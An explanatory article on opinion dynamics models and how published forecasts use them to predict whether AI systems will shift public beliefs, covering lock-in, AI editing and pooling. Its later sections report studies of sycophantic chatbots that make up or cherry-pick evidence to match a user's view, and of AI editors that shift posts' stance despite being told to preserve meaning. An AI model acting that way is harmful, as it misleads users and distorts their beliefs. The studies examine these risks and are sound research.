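# How reliable are models that predict AI systems will shift human beliefs?

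## What a forecast of AI-driven belief change is made of

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people's opinions change when they encounter the opinions of others, and how those changes add up across a population. Social psychologists and statisticians started the field in the mid-twentieth century, and physicists and computer scientists joined later. Its formulas now matter for forecasting whether AI systems will push people toward one view, make their views more alike, or keep their views from changing. Any such forecast depends on an *update rule*, a formula for how a person's opinion changes after encountering another opinion. An *opinion dynamics model* applies the update rule repeatedly to many people who influence one another.

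Take an imaginary chatbot that leans one way. Millions of people ask it about housing, and whenever rent control comes up, its answers favour capping rents. Put opinions on a scale from 0 (firmly against caps) to 1 (firmly for them). The public averages 0.5 and the chatbot sits at 0.8. Where will the public be in ten years? Those facts don't settle it. A forecaster has to fix five more things:

1. how to measure an opinion;
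2. the update rule;
3. who influences whom, and how strongly;
4. how the AI enters: as a source whose opinion never changes, as an editor of the messages people send each other, or as a learner that also updates its own opinion;
5. the time horizon.

Measurement matters because the rules do arithmetic on opinions, and "opinion" can mean several things. A belief is what a person takes to be true, such as that rent caps slow down building. An attitude is how favourably she regards something, such as rent caps or landlords. A preference is how she ranks options, such as caps over housing subsidies. An expressed opinion is what she says or ticks on a form when asked, which can differ from what she privately thinks. *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), notes that people may overstate a view as a bargaining signal or tone it down because of a taboo.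 A chatbot could therefore change what people feel able to say without changing their attitudes.

The scale used to measure belief also matters. Scales range from yes/no answers to a continuous line, with five-point agreement scales and the European Social Survey's 0-to-10 scale in between. If everyone in the example moves up by 0.03, the result of a yes/no poll may stay the same or change sharply, depending on how many people started just below the middle.

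### Averaging

Under the DeGroot rule, each person's next opinion is a fixed weighted average of their own and others' current opinions:

x(t+1) = W x(t)

Here t counts rounds of influence, x(t) is the list of all n people's opinions in round t, and W is an n-by-n table of weights. The entry wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j's opinion, and wᵢᵢ is the weight she gives to her own. No weight is negative and each row adds up to 1. For one person the formula reads:

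xᵢ(t+1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)

Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, work through an example with three people, in which the middle person hears both neighbours and each neighbour hears only the middle person. Everyone gives equal weight to each opinion they hear, including their own. All three end up with the same opinion, a weighted average of their starting opinions with a weight of 3/7 on the middle person's and 2/7 on each neighbour's. If the middle person starts at 1 and the neighbours at 0, the group settles at about 0.43.

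The group normally reaches consensus. If everyone gives some weight to their own opinion, the group will reach consensus from any starting opinions if and only if at least one member influences everyone else, directly or through a chain of other members. The sizes of the weights affect where the consensus lies and how quickly the group reaches it, but not whether it does.

The chatbot can be added to W as one more member, with a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on everyone else. When a single source never changes its opinion and reaches everyone, the DeGroot rule moves the whole population to that opinion. If the chatbot stays at 0.8, the public ends at 0.8 even if each person gives it a weight of one in a thousand, and the starting opinions of millions of people have no effect on the result. A rival chatbot fixed at 0.2 would prevent consensus, but the starting opinions still wouldn't matter.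 Proskurnikov and Tempo show that when several fixed sources between them reach everyone, the sources' opinions alone determine where everyone else finishes.

The Friedkin-Johnsen rule adds an anchor. Each person averages as before but also stays partly attached to where they started:

xᵢ(t+1) = gᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − gᵢ)[wᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)]

The new symbol gᵢ is person i's *stubbornness*, the weight she keeps on her starting opinion xᵢ(0). It runs from 0, which gives back the DeGroot rule, to 1, which means she never moves. (Many papers write the formula with susceptibility, 1 − gᵢ, instead.)

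When people are anchored to their starting opinions, disagreement lasts in the long run unless everyone with some stubbornness agreed at the outset. *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) repeats an example from Friedkin and Johnsen that includes a fixed source. Four people start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 on a 100-point scale, and the third never changes. With the anchors, they finish at roughly 60, 60, 75 and 75. Without the anchors but with the same influence weights, the DeGroot rule brings all four to 75.

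### Ignoring distant opinions

Bounded confidence is the idea that people are influenced only by opinions within a set distance of their own. In the Hegselmann-Krause version, everybody updates at once, and each person moves to the plain average of all the opinions, her own included, that lie within a distance ε of hers:

xᵢ(t+1) = the average of xⱼ(t) over every j with |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε

The long-run outcome depends on ε, the confidence bound. Hegselmann and Krause gave 625 simulated people random opinions between 0 and 1 and applied the rule until no opinion changed, which took fewer than 15 rounds. The group ended with 38 separate opinions when ε was 0.01, two when it was 0.15, and one when it was 0.25.

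The two camps form without any dislike between people. People at the ends of the scale have neighbours on only one side, so they drift inward and form clusters. The clusters then draw in people from the less crowded parts of the scale around them, until a gap wider than ε opens in the middle, which never closes under this rule.

In the other version, from Deffuant, Neau and colleagues (2000), in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, people meet in random pairs. If two opinions differ by less than ε, both people move toward each other:

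xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + μ[xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)]
xⱼ(t+1) = xⱼ(t) + μ[xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)]

The number μ is the share of the gap between two opinions that each one moves, and it is at most 0.5, where they meet halfway. If the opinions are further apart than the bound ε, neither changes, because in the words of Deffuant and colleagues "they do not even bother to discuss". This version also ends in agreement when ε is large and in separate clusters when it is small, with at most about 1/(2ε) clusters on a scale from 0 to 1.

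The two versions can predict different outcomes for the same population. According to Starnini and colleagues, complete consensus in a very large population requires a bound of about 0.2 in the Hegselmann-Krause version, if each person can hear a great many others, and 0.5 in the Deffuant version. At a bound of 0.3, the first version therefore predicts complete consensus and the second does not, so saying that people ignore distant opinions does not fully specify a model.

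With a bound of 0.2, the chatbot at 0.8 directly moves only people already at 0.6 or above. It may also move someone at 0.5 indirectly, through acquaintances at 0.65 whose own opinions are rising, as long as those acquaintances stay within 0.2 of that person. It may never influence someone at 0.1, even indirectly.

### Weighing evidence

The rules so far treat an opinion as a position that other positions pull on. Bayesian updating treats it as a probability that a claim is true, which evidence should raise or lower:

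P(H|E) / P(¬H|E) = [P(E|H) / P(E|¬H)] × [P(H) / P(¬H)]

H is the claim, ¬H is its denial and E is the new evidence. P(H) is the probability a person gives the claim before seeing the evidence, and P(H|E) is the probability she gives it afterwards. P(E|H) and P(E|¬H) are the chances of seeing that evidence if the claim is true and if it is false. The ratio of P(E|H) to P(E|¬H) determines how much the evidence changes the odds she gives the claim.

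Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that rent caps do not slow building. She knows the chatbot leans toward this view, and estimates that it would endorse the claim 90% of the time if the claim were true and 60% of the time if the claim were false. An endorsement then multiplies her odds by 1.5, the ratio of those two probabilities, and raises her belief from 50% to 60%. If she expected the same answer whether or not the claim were true, the ratio would be 1 and her belief wouldn't change. Asking again adds little because the second answer comes from the same system with the same lean. If she mistakenly treated ten endorsements as independent evidence, her belief would rise to 98%.

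Under Bayesian updating, people who start far apart eventually agree on the truth if independent evidence that bears on the claim keeps arriving, they judge correctly how that evidence came about, and none of them ruled out the truth at the start. The ten false witnesses show how important the second condition is. Bayesian updating also needs a claim that can be true or false, so it fits a preference for caps over subsidies much less well than it fits the belief that caps don't slow building.

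Averaging can also lead a group to the truth under some conditions. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2014), a survey for mathematicians, considers people who each start with a private signal that is somewhat more likely to be right than wrong and then follow the DeGroot rule. The group's final opinion is most likely to be on the correct side when every member's signal carries equal weight, which is far from the case in a population where one voice carries most of the weight.

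Mossel and Tamuz also describe an ongoing disagreement between modellers who use simple rules and those who use Bayesian models. Defenders of simple rules argue that they assume little about people. Bayesians answer that a modeller who is free to pick the rule can pick one that produces whatever result they want, so it is safer to assume only that people are rational. The Bayesian objection is worth taking seriously when reading a forecast, even if real people turn out to be poor Bayesians.

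### The AI's role and the time horizon

The rent-control case shows how much the remaining choices matter. Suppose each person gives the chatbot a weight of 1% and spreads the other 99% evenly over the public. The chatbot stays at 0.8, and the public's average starts at 0.5. The table shows that average at different times.

| Rule | After 1 round | After 10 | After 100 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
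| DeGroot | 0.503 | 0.529 | 0.690 | 0.800 |
| Friedkin-Johnsen, stubbornness 0.01 | 0.503 | 0.527 | 0.629 | 0.649 |
| Friedkin-Johnsen, stubbornness 0.2 | 0.502 | 0.510 | 0.512 | 0.512 |

The three rows are practically the same after one round, so it would be hard to distinguish them by measuring opinions right after a single conversation. In the long run, however, one forecast predicts that the public will be converted and another that it will barely move. A stubbornness of 0.01 is enough to halve the final effect, but would be very hard to detect after one conversation.

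The formulas also don't specify how long a round lasts. Under the DeGroot rule with these weights, the public moves halfway to the chatbot's opinion in 69 rounds, which is about ten weeks if a round is a day and nearly six years if it is a month. A forecast of what happens "eventually" can therefore be mathematically correct without predicting what happens in the next decade.

All of this treats the chatbot as a fixed source, the simplest of the three roles. Starnini and colleagues trace this role to Taylor's 1968 model, in which outside sources, such as mass media, broadcast unchanging opinions to a population.

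If the chatbot also learns from its users, moving 1% of the way toward their average each round, the two sides converge at 0.65 under the DeGroot rule instead of 0.8. If it moves 9% of the way, they converge at 0.53, and the chatbot's belief has changed far more than the users' beliefs.

An AI editor has no position of its own for people to converge on. Suppose an AI writing assistant makes every message sound 0.01 more favourable to rent caps than its author is. Under DeGroot averaging, nothing pulls people back toward their initial opinions, so the average opinion rises until it reaches the end of the scale. With a stubbornness of 0.2, the same editing raises the average from 0.50 to 0.54, where it stops.

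### Where the rules came from

None of these formulas was originally meant to predict public opinion. According to Proskurnikov and Tempo, the social psychologist John French published the earliest version of the averaging rule in 1956 because he wanted a mathematical measure of social power, a person's ability to steer a group. In 1974, Morris DeGroot proposed his rule as a practical way for experts with different probability distributions over the same outcomes to arrive at a shared one.

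Such reliable consensus is a defect in a model meant to explain lasting disagreement, and Robert Abelson raised the problem in 1964, before DeGroot's paper. He had found that a broad class of such models ends in universal agreement, and he wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get the two opposed camps that studies of divided communities kept finding. Much of the later work tries to answer him. Friedkin and Johnsen's 1990 rule keeps people apart by anchoring them to their starting opinions. Bounded confidence models do it by cutting off influence between people whose opinions are too far apart. *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, a 2007 survey, reports that Krause and Hegselmann presented this idea in 2000, as did Deffuant's group independently. Hegselmann and Krause published a longer treatment in 2002.

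If a rule produces two camps in a model, that rule is sufficient to create the pattern. Researchers can also use the model to explore what-if questions, which is the value Starnini and colleagues see in idealised models. But this doesn't show that the rule produced the camps in any actual country, because anchoring and bounded confidence both lead to lasting disagreement, and researchers can't tell them apart from that outcome alone.

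Peralta, Kertész and Iñiguez (2022) write in *Opinion dynamics in social networks* that modellers have often justified their rules by common sense instead of empirical validation. Mossel and Tamuz regard the models they survey as allegories at most. The Friedkin-Johnsen rule is a partial exception, because researchers have tested it in experiments with small and medium-sized groups.

The DeGroot rule began as a procedure for reconciling experts' opinions. A forecaster who adds a chatbot to it is using it to make a factual claim about how millions of people respond to a machine. Choosing weights that fit existing data (calibration) isn't enough to establish that claim. The model also has to predict data that wasn't used to choose the weights (validation), and do so accurately.

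## Finding the update rule inside published forecasts about AI

In a published forecast, the update rule is usually the equation with someone's belief at time t+1 on the left-hand side, whatever the paper calls it. Each number on the right-hand side comes from a measurement of people, a measurement of an AI system, or the modeller's own choice. In two recent forecasts, one about chatbots that learn from their users and one about AI tools that edit what people write, the modellers chose the numbers that determine the outcome.

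### Double-counting and lock-in

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that chatbots and their users could get stuck in false beliefs together. Developers train the chatbot on what users say. The chatbot repeats it, users take the repetition as new confirmation, and their firmer beliefs go into the next round of training.

The update rule is Bayesian updating with one built-in mistake. N agents, one AI and N−1 people, estimate the same unknown number, such as the effect of rent caps on building. Each agent takes a noisy measurement every round. Each person combines her own measurements with the AI's latest belief but never talks to the other people. The AI combines its own measurements with everyone's latest beliefs.

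A Bayesian who combines independent estimates weights each one by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. Precision doubles when the number of measurements doubles, and the precisions of independent estimates add up. In the model, each side also applies a discount to the other's precision:

person's precision = precision of her own measurements + λ₂ × the AI's precision
AI's precision = precision of its own measurements + λ₁ × the sum of the people's precisions

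Here λ₂ is a person's trust in the AI and λ₁ is the AI's trust in each person. A trust of 0 means ignoring the other's belief, and 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. Qiu and colleagues collect these values in a *trust matrix*, which resembles the DeGroot table of weights except that its rows don't have to add up to 1, so confidence can grow without new evidence.

Each user mistakenly treats the AI's belief as an independent source, although it already contains her own earlier belief. Suppose one user's precision rises by one unit. The AI's precision then rises by λ₁, and each of the N−1 users gains λ₁λ₂ from the AI. The original unit thus adds (N−1)λ₁λ₂ units across the population, which feed back into the AI's belief in the same way.

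Old evidence loses weight with every trip around the loop if (N−1)λ₁λ₂ is below 1, so new measurements correct the errors, but it gains weight if the product is above 1. At 1.1, evidence that entered the loop 50 trips ago has 117 times its original weight, so new measurements hardly matter and the population's beliefs stay where chance errors in the early measurements put them. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge to the truth when the product is 1 or less, and that they have zero probability of doing so when it is greater than 1. In their numerical runs, all 15 populations ended on a false value at 1.1 and approached the true one at 0.9.

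They describe the threshold as a fairly weak condition, using a population of 101 as an example. If people's trust in the AI and the AI's trust in people are both 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1, which is exactly 1. Any more trust on either side leads to lock-in, even though people and the AI both discount each other's beliefs by a factor of almost ten.

The example depends on what happens to λ₁ as the number of users grows. Keep λ₁ at 0.1 and give the chatbot 100 million users, and lock-in requires each user to trust it by only one part in ten million. Now suppose instead that the AI's trust in each user is 1/(N−1), so that it treats its whole user base as one average witness. The product becomes

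(N−1) × 1/(N−1) × λ₂ = λ₂

and the population size drops out. Lock-in now requires λ₂ to be above 1, meaning that people trust the AI more than themselves. Some people may well do that on some subjects, but it is a much stronger condition than the one in the example. Qiu and colleagues recognise the problem in a footnote, where they write that the condition doesn't automatically hold for very large N because people trust each member of a group less as the group grows. The footnote deserves more attention than it gets, since between these two versions of λ₁ the required trust in the AI differs by a factor of ten million.

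The theorem also doesn't give the size of the error. "False" means only that the population doesn't converge to exactly the right number. Measurement errors in this model are independent from person to person, so in a large population they can mostly cancel before the loop stops the average from changing, leaving a belief that is false but very close to the truth. A large and lasting error would need a mistake that many users share or one that the AI introduces.

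#### The simulation and the conversation logs

Qiu and colleagues also ran the loop with language models in place of equations. They had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people with different views on a question from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. Another copy played a trusted authority that read all 100 views, combined them and sent the result back. The simulated people then revised their views according to a level of trust written into their instructions, such as "high trust". On all four questions they tested, the group converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring, the average view began close to 0.5 and ended around 0.9.

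Plain averaging can't produce that last result, because an authority that only relayed the average would have kept the group near 0.5. Something in how GPT-4.1-Nano summarises or revises views pushed the group away from 0.5. That could be a real hazard of AI summaries, but the theorem describes a different mechanism, and language models are doubtful stand-ins for people.

The team's evidence from real users came from WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models on a third-party website. They extracted the concepts in each conversation and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad groups near the root. Their diversity score is high when two randomly chosen concepts tend to be on distant branches. The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

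If retraining on users' data feeds a loop, diversity should start falling faster when an updated model replaces the old one. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on the day of the switch is a hint of cause and effect. On the main measure the trend bent downward at all three switches in the data. Other results were less tidy:

- Over the year, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5.
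- On one alternative measure of diversity, one of the three bends went upward, just short of statistical significance.
- Among the most active 1% of users, diversity was lower after updates on all six versions of the measure, but only two of the six results were statistically significant. The main measure had a p-value of 0.07.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence. They write that they couldn't rule out every confounder and aren't yet certain why the drops happened.

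Even a clean result would test the forecast only indirectly. A new version of a model differs from the old one in many ways, any of which could change what people ask about. The diversity of concepts is also a weak proxy for the diversity of beliefs, because people on opposite sides of the abortion debate mention much the same concepts. The logs also provide no estimate of λ₁ or λ₂, so we can't tell from them which side of the threshold a real population is on.

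### AI as an editor

The second forecast starts from much better measurements. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models from five families short human-written texts on 13 contested topics, including gun control, feminism and nuclear energy. The models were told to turn an argument into a social media post or improve an existing post, and were explicitly instructed to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. Automatic classifiers scored each text before and after editing, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

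Edits by Google's gemma-3-12b-it, the model that the team used for its simulations, shifted posts toward the "in favour" side on every topic except atheism, where they shifted posts toward "against". The other models mostly did the same. A model's stated opinion only roughly predicted how it edited, with a correlation of 0.41. On atheism, the models expressed a positive opinion when asked but edited posts in the negative direction. This part of the forecast is a measurement of what AI systems do, though it relies on classifiers rather than human readers, and Tsirtsis and colleagues say that human judges would be a useful check.

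To get from edited posts to public opinion, they put the editor inside the Friedkin-Johnsen rule. The only change is that each person sees other people's opinions after editing:

xᵢ(t+1) = gᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − gᵢ)[wᵢ₁f(x₁(t)) + … + wᵢₙf(xₙ(t))]

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

As before, gᵢ is stubbornness, which Tsirtsis and colleagues write as λ. The function f represents the editor. It leaves an opinion of ν unchanged and pulls every other opinion toward ν, and m is the share of the distance that remains after the edit. With m at 0.9, each edit closes a tenth of the gap. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the editor to an "invisible neighbor" who sits next to everybody and always holds opinion ν.

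How far does average opinion move in the long run? The answer is simple if everyone is equally stubborn and nobody is more influential than anyone else. Without AI, the average then never changes from its starting value x̄(0). With the editor, it settles where another round leaves it unchanged:

x̄ = g x̄(0) + (1 − g)[m x̄ + (1 − m)ν]

Solving for x̄ and subtracting the starting average gives

x̄ − x̄(0) = (1 − g) / [g + (1 − g)(1 − m)] × (1 − m)(ν − x̄(0))

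The last part, (1 − m)(ν − x̄(0)), is the bias that one round of editing adds to the population's starting opinions. The fraction in front of it is the amplification factor. The network magnifies the editor's bias when this factor is above 1 and damps it when the factor is below 1.

Take a population that averages 0.5, an editor with ν at 0.8, and m at 0.9. One round of editing makes the average message 0.03 more favourable than its author. The long-run effect depends on stubbornness:

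| Stubbornness | Amplification factor | Long-run average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.6 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.51 |

The network amplifies the AI's bias when people's stubbornness is below about 0.47, where the factor equals 1, and damps it when stubbornness is higher. Tsirtsis and colleagues didn't measure stubbornness. As it approaches zero, the factor approaches 10, which is enough to move the whole population to the editor's neutral point, as in the DeGroot result for a single unchanging source.

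The simulations have the same gap. They use real maps of who follows whom, including a Twitter network of about 80,000 users, and editing functions estimated from gemma-3-12b-it's actual edits, but the people are invented. The team drew each user's stubbornness and starting opinion from bell curves of their own choosing, picked a fraction of users to be AI adopters, and assumed that adopters accept every edit. Across the settings for abortion, the long-run shift in average opinion was as much as 8.9 times the one-off bias. It was larger when users were less stubborn, as the formula implies.

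"Up to 8.9 times" is therefore the top of a range that the modellers set. They had reason to choose the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, since it has experimental support, but that support comes largely from people in discussion with one another. Those experiments don't provide a value of g for someone scrolling past AI-polished posts, who might discount a post that sounds machine-written or skip it. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large user study on a real platform to measure effects across the network, which is the right next step.

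A forecast of a long-run equilibrium also depends on the AI system staying the same for long enough to reach it. The team audited the "Explain this post" button on X, which asks the chatbot Grok for context on other people's posts. They collected 1,170 statements of context on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Grok backed up the anti-abortion posts considerably more often than the others. The difference became statistically insignificant when one line was removed from X's published instructions, an instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives". A company can change a line like that quickly. It can also withdraw a feature entirely, as LinkedIn did after a little over two years with its post-improvement tool, one of the features that motivated the research.

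### AI that pools everyone's opinions

Modellers have also added chatbots to bounded confidence models. Rodrigo (2025), in *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles*, gave 500 simulated people random opinions and access to an "Oracle", an AI whose opinion is always the average of the community's. When people listened to the Oracle no matter how far its opinion was from theirs, everyone converged on one opinion, even if each person gave it a weight of only 1%. When they listened to the Oracle only if its opinion fell within their confidence bound, separate camps usually survived.

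In the first result, two camps that ignore each other both move 1% of the way toward the same Oracle each round, so the gap between them shrinks by 1% each round. If they start 0.5 apart, the gap falls to 0.08, the confidence bound in many of Rodrigo's runs, after about 180 rounds, and from then on they influence each other directly. So the forecasts "chatbots will end polarisation" and "chatbots will leave it alone" differ only in whether they assume that people apply the same confidence bound to a machine as to a person.

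Rodrigo also tried giving some people direct evidence about the true answer. With the Oracle, giving it to 5% of the population could be enough to bring everyone to the truth, if everyone listened to the Oracle and gave it enough weight. Contrary to Rodrigo's expectation, when everyone already had such evidence, a heavily weighted Oracle could slow their progress toward the truth, because opinions first bunched around the community's average and only then drifted to the truth. The study uses no data on people, and Rodrigo offers the results as hypotheses to test.

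Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, put a similar AI into the DeGroot rule. Each person starts with one noisy but unbiased signal about the truth. After that she averages her acquaintances' beliefs and gives some weight to an AI's output, while the AI's output moves toward a weighted average of everyone's beliefs:

AI's next output = ρ × its current output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of current beliefs

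Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a developer who doesn't know the exact shape of the social network can choose training weights that bring the consensus closer to the average of all the original signals, as long as retraining is slow enough. When retraining is too fast (a low ρ), no range of weights reliably helps, because the AI keeps learning from beliefs it has already influenced. In their model, separate AIs for separate topics or communities do better than one global AI.

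Acemoglu and colleagues' model uses the DeGroot rule, so it can't predict polarisation or a consensus outside the range of people's starting signals. It also assumes that people receive no new evidence after the first round. In Qiu and colleagues' lock-in model, people keep measuring the world indefinitely, and below the threshold those measurements prevent lock-in. Both papers find that feedback between AI and users can be harmful, but testing the first would require data on retraining speed and the weights of different groups, while testing the second would require data on levels of trust.

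### Chatbots that agree with their users

A third group of models concerns sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whatever the user seems to think. News reports describe users who became certain of bizarre ideas after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this could happen to a perfectly rational person.

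In the model, a user is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round she voices an opinion, and the bot looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one. An impartial bot picks one at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic bot reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, even if it has to make something up. She believes the bot is impartial and updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

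Each piece of evidence points to the truth 60% of the time, so every reply multiplies the simulated user's odds by 1.5, up or down. If twelve more replies support the false answer than the true one, she goes from 50% to over 99% sure of the false answer, the level that Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When the bot was always sycophantic, half of the users spiralled. When 10% of its replies were sycophantic, spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot.

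Two remedies reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. A bot limited to true facts still caused some spirals by choosing which facts to mention. Users who knew the bot might be sycophantic, and estimated how sycophantic it was, did far better. They were most at risk from moderate sycophancy, because they quickly noticed extreme sycophancy.

Chandra and colleagues write that they fixed the main settings "arbitrarily" within a plausible range, and that changing them alters how common spirals are but not which conditions are worse. They cite a measured rate of 50% to 70% as a guide to how sycophantic real chatbots are. That rate comes from tests on medical and mathematical questions, where a chatbot could give in to a user who disagreed with it. Giving in to an objection differs from picking the most flattering evidence in every reply, so we can't use the rate to place real chatbots on the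 model's scale.

Chandra and colleagues treat the ideal Bayesian as an upper limit on how well people could resist delusion, so that if she is vulnerable, everyone is. But she is vulnerable because she updates fully on every reply. Someone who barely updates on anything a chatbot tells her would be a poor Bayesian and quite hard to delude. The model makes a real contribution by showing that spirals don't require irrationality, but it can't be used to estimate how often they happen.

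One model of sycophancy has been tested on people. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) worked out that a Bayesian who asks for evidence and gets examples chosen to fit her current guess becomes surer of the guess but, on average, gets no closer to the truth. They then had 557 people play a game in which a chatbot showed them the numbers 2, 4, 6 and they had to guess the rule. The rule was "even numbers", but many people first guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and saw another sequence.

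Of the participants who used an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw randomly chosen sequences of even numbers. Confidence rose by 5.4 points on average with the ordinary chatbot and fell by 56.8 points with the random sequences. The ordinary chatbot's results were close to those of a version that the researchers had told to confirm people's guesses.

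Those results support the direction of the model's prediction. They also suggest that in this game the chatbot did harm mostly by withholding surprises that would have lowered people's confidence, and did little to raise it further. Confidence had limited room to rise, since it must have started at about 57 or higher to fall that far. In the random-sequence group, 16% of people dropped out before giving a final rating, compared with 2% in the group that received confirming examples, which makes the comparison of confidence slightly less reliable. Batista and Griffiths point out that the task is abstract and the stakes are low. The typical participant finished in under six minutes, so the study can't show whether confidence keeps rising over weeks of conversation.

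*Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) extends the model of the spiral from one user to a whole society. In the model, each person's belief can settle in an accurate state or a delusional one, and chatbots help keep people in the delusional one. People are also drawn toward their neighbours' beliefs, except for a few well-connected "teachers", who ignore everyone else and move toward the truth at a constant speed. Ghosh and colleagues derive the time at which the teachers bring everyone else out of the delusion. They also find that, if the teachers start out deluded enough, a few who learn fast do more good than many who learn slowly.

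This optimistic result comes almost directly from the update rule. The teachers' certainty keeps growing without limit, and their influence on others grows in proportion to the gap between them, so it eventually overcomes any resistance. Under bounded confidence, the same teachers could move out of other people's range and lose all influence over them. Ghosh and colleagues assume the value of every parameter, including the strength of social influence, and have no data on whether people respond more or less to someone whose views are far from their own.

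### Measured and assumed parts

The table separates what each group of researchers measured from what they assumed about people and AI.

| Forecast | Update rule | Measured | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues: chatbots and users lock in false beliefs | Bayesian updating with double-counting | Diversity of concepts in chatbot conversations before and after model updates | Trust between people and AI; users treat the AI as an independent source |
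| Tsirtsis and colleagues: AI editing shifts average opinion | Friedkin-Johnsen | Bias in AI edits; who follows whom on social networks | Stubbornness; starting opinions; share of users who adopt AI; acceptance of every edit |
| Rodrigo: an AI that averages opinions can bring consensus | Hegselmann-Krause bounded confidence | Nothing | Confidence bound; weight on the AI; whether the bound applies to the AI |
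| Acemoglu and colleagues: fast retraining makes a global AI an unreliable aid to learning | DeGroot | Nothing | Weights on other people and on the AI; no new evidence after the start |
| Chandra and colleagues: sycophancy can delude rational users | Bayesian updating | Nothing new; a sycophancy rate from earlier tests of chatbots | Strength of evidence; full updating on every reply |
| Batista and Griffiths: sycophancy raises confidence without progress toward the truth | Bayesian updating | Discovery rates and confidence of 557 people over three rounds | The same process holds for political and personal beliefs and over longer periods |
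| Ghosh and colleagues: a few well-connected teachers can end a collective delusion | Two resting points plus attraction to neighbours | Nothing | Every parameter; influence that grows with distance |

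## Deciding what would count as a fair test

Suppose a researcher wants to measure an update rule instead of assuming one. She recruits a man who puts himself at 0.2 on some question and has him talk with an AI system that stays at 0.8. Afterwards he is at 0.26, so he has moved a tenth of the way across a gap of 0.6. Several rules fit that result:

- Under the DeGroot rule, he gives the AI a weight of 0.1. Each exchange leaves nine-tenths of the remaining gap, so after ten exchanges the gap is 0.6 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.21 and he is at 0.59. In the end he reaches 0.80.
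- Under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule with a stubbornness of 0.3, a first step of 0.06 requires a weight of 1/7 on the AI, because 0.7 × 1/7 × 0.6 = 0.06. The rule becomes x(t+1) = 0.14 + 0.6x(t), and he stops at 0.14/0.4 = 0.35.
- Under a fading rule, he moves a tenth of the way to the AI in each exchange, but before the next exchange his distance from 0.2 shrinks to 40% of what it was. He drops from 0.26 to 0.224, rises to 0.282, drops again, and soon alternates between about 0.24 and 0.29. (At the low point his distance d from 0.2 solves d = 0.4 × (0.06 + 0.9d), so d is 0.0375.)
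- Under bounded confidence with a limit above 0.6, he follows the DeGroot path to 0.80. With a limit below 0.6 he never moves.

| Rule | After 1 exchange | After 2 | After 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeGroot, weight 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.314 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Friedkin-Johnsen, stubbornness 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.296 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Fading, 40% survives | 0.26 | 0.282 | 0.29 | 0.24 to 0.29 |
| Bounded confidence, limit above 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.314 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
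| Bounded confidence, limit below 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The experiment rules out only the forecast in the last row. The other four range from 0.24 to 0.80, and a larger sample wouldn't narrow that range because they all predict the same first step.

Repeating the exchange makes the predictions easier to tell apart. After two exchanges they still differ by only about 0.02, which takes many participants to detect, but after ten they differ by as much as 0.30.

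The researcher also needs to measure opinions after a delay, and more than once. If the 40% that survives the first gap were permanent, the man would in effect follow the DeGroot rule with a weight of 0.04 and still end at 0.80. The temporary and permanent versions both put him at 0.224 just before the second exchange, so the researcher can't distinguish them with a single follow-up measurement.

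To distinguish DeGroot from bounded confidence with a wide limit, the researcher also has to vary the starting distance between the person and the AI, because repetition and delay don't separate the two models. If the limit is 0.65, someone at 0.1 who faces a gap of 0.7 doesn't move under bounded confidence but moves by 0.07 under DeGroot. Varying the AI's position at random is better than comparing people who start in different places, since people at the end of a scale may also be surer of their views.

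Finally, the researcher has to test the rule on new data. If she fits a separate stubbornness value for each participant, the Friedkin-Johnsen rule can reproduce any before-and-after pair of beliefs in which someone moved part of the way toward the AI, so a perfect fit to those pairs is no evidence for the rule.

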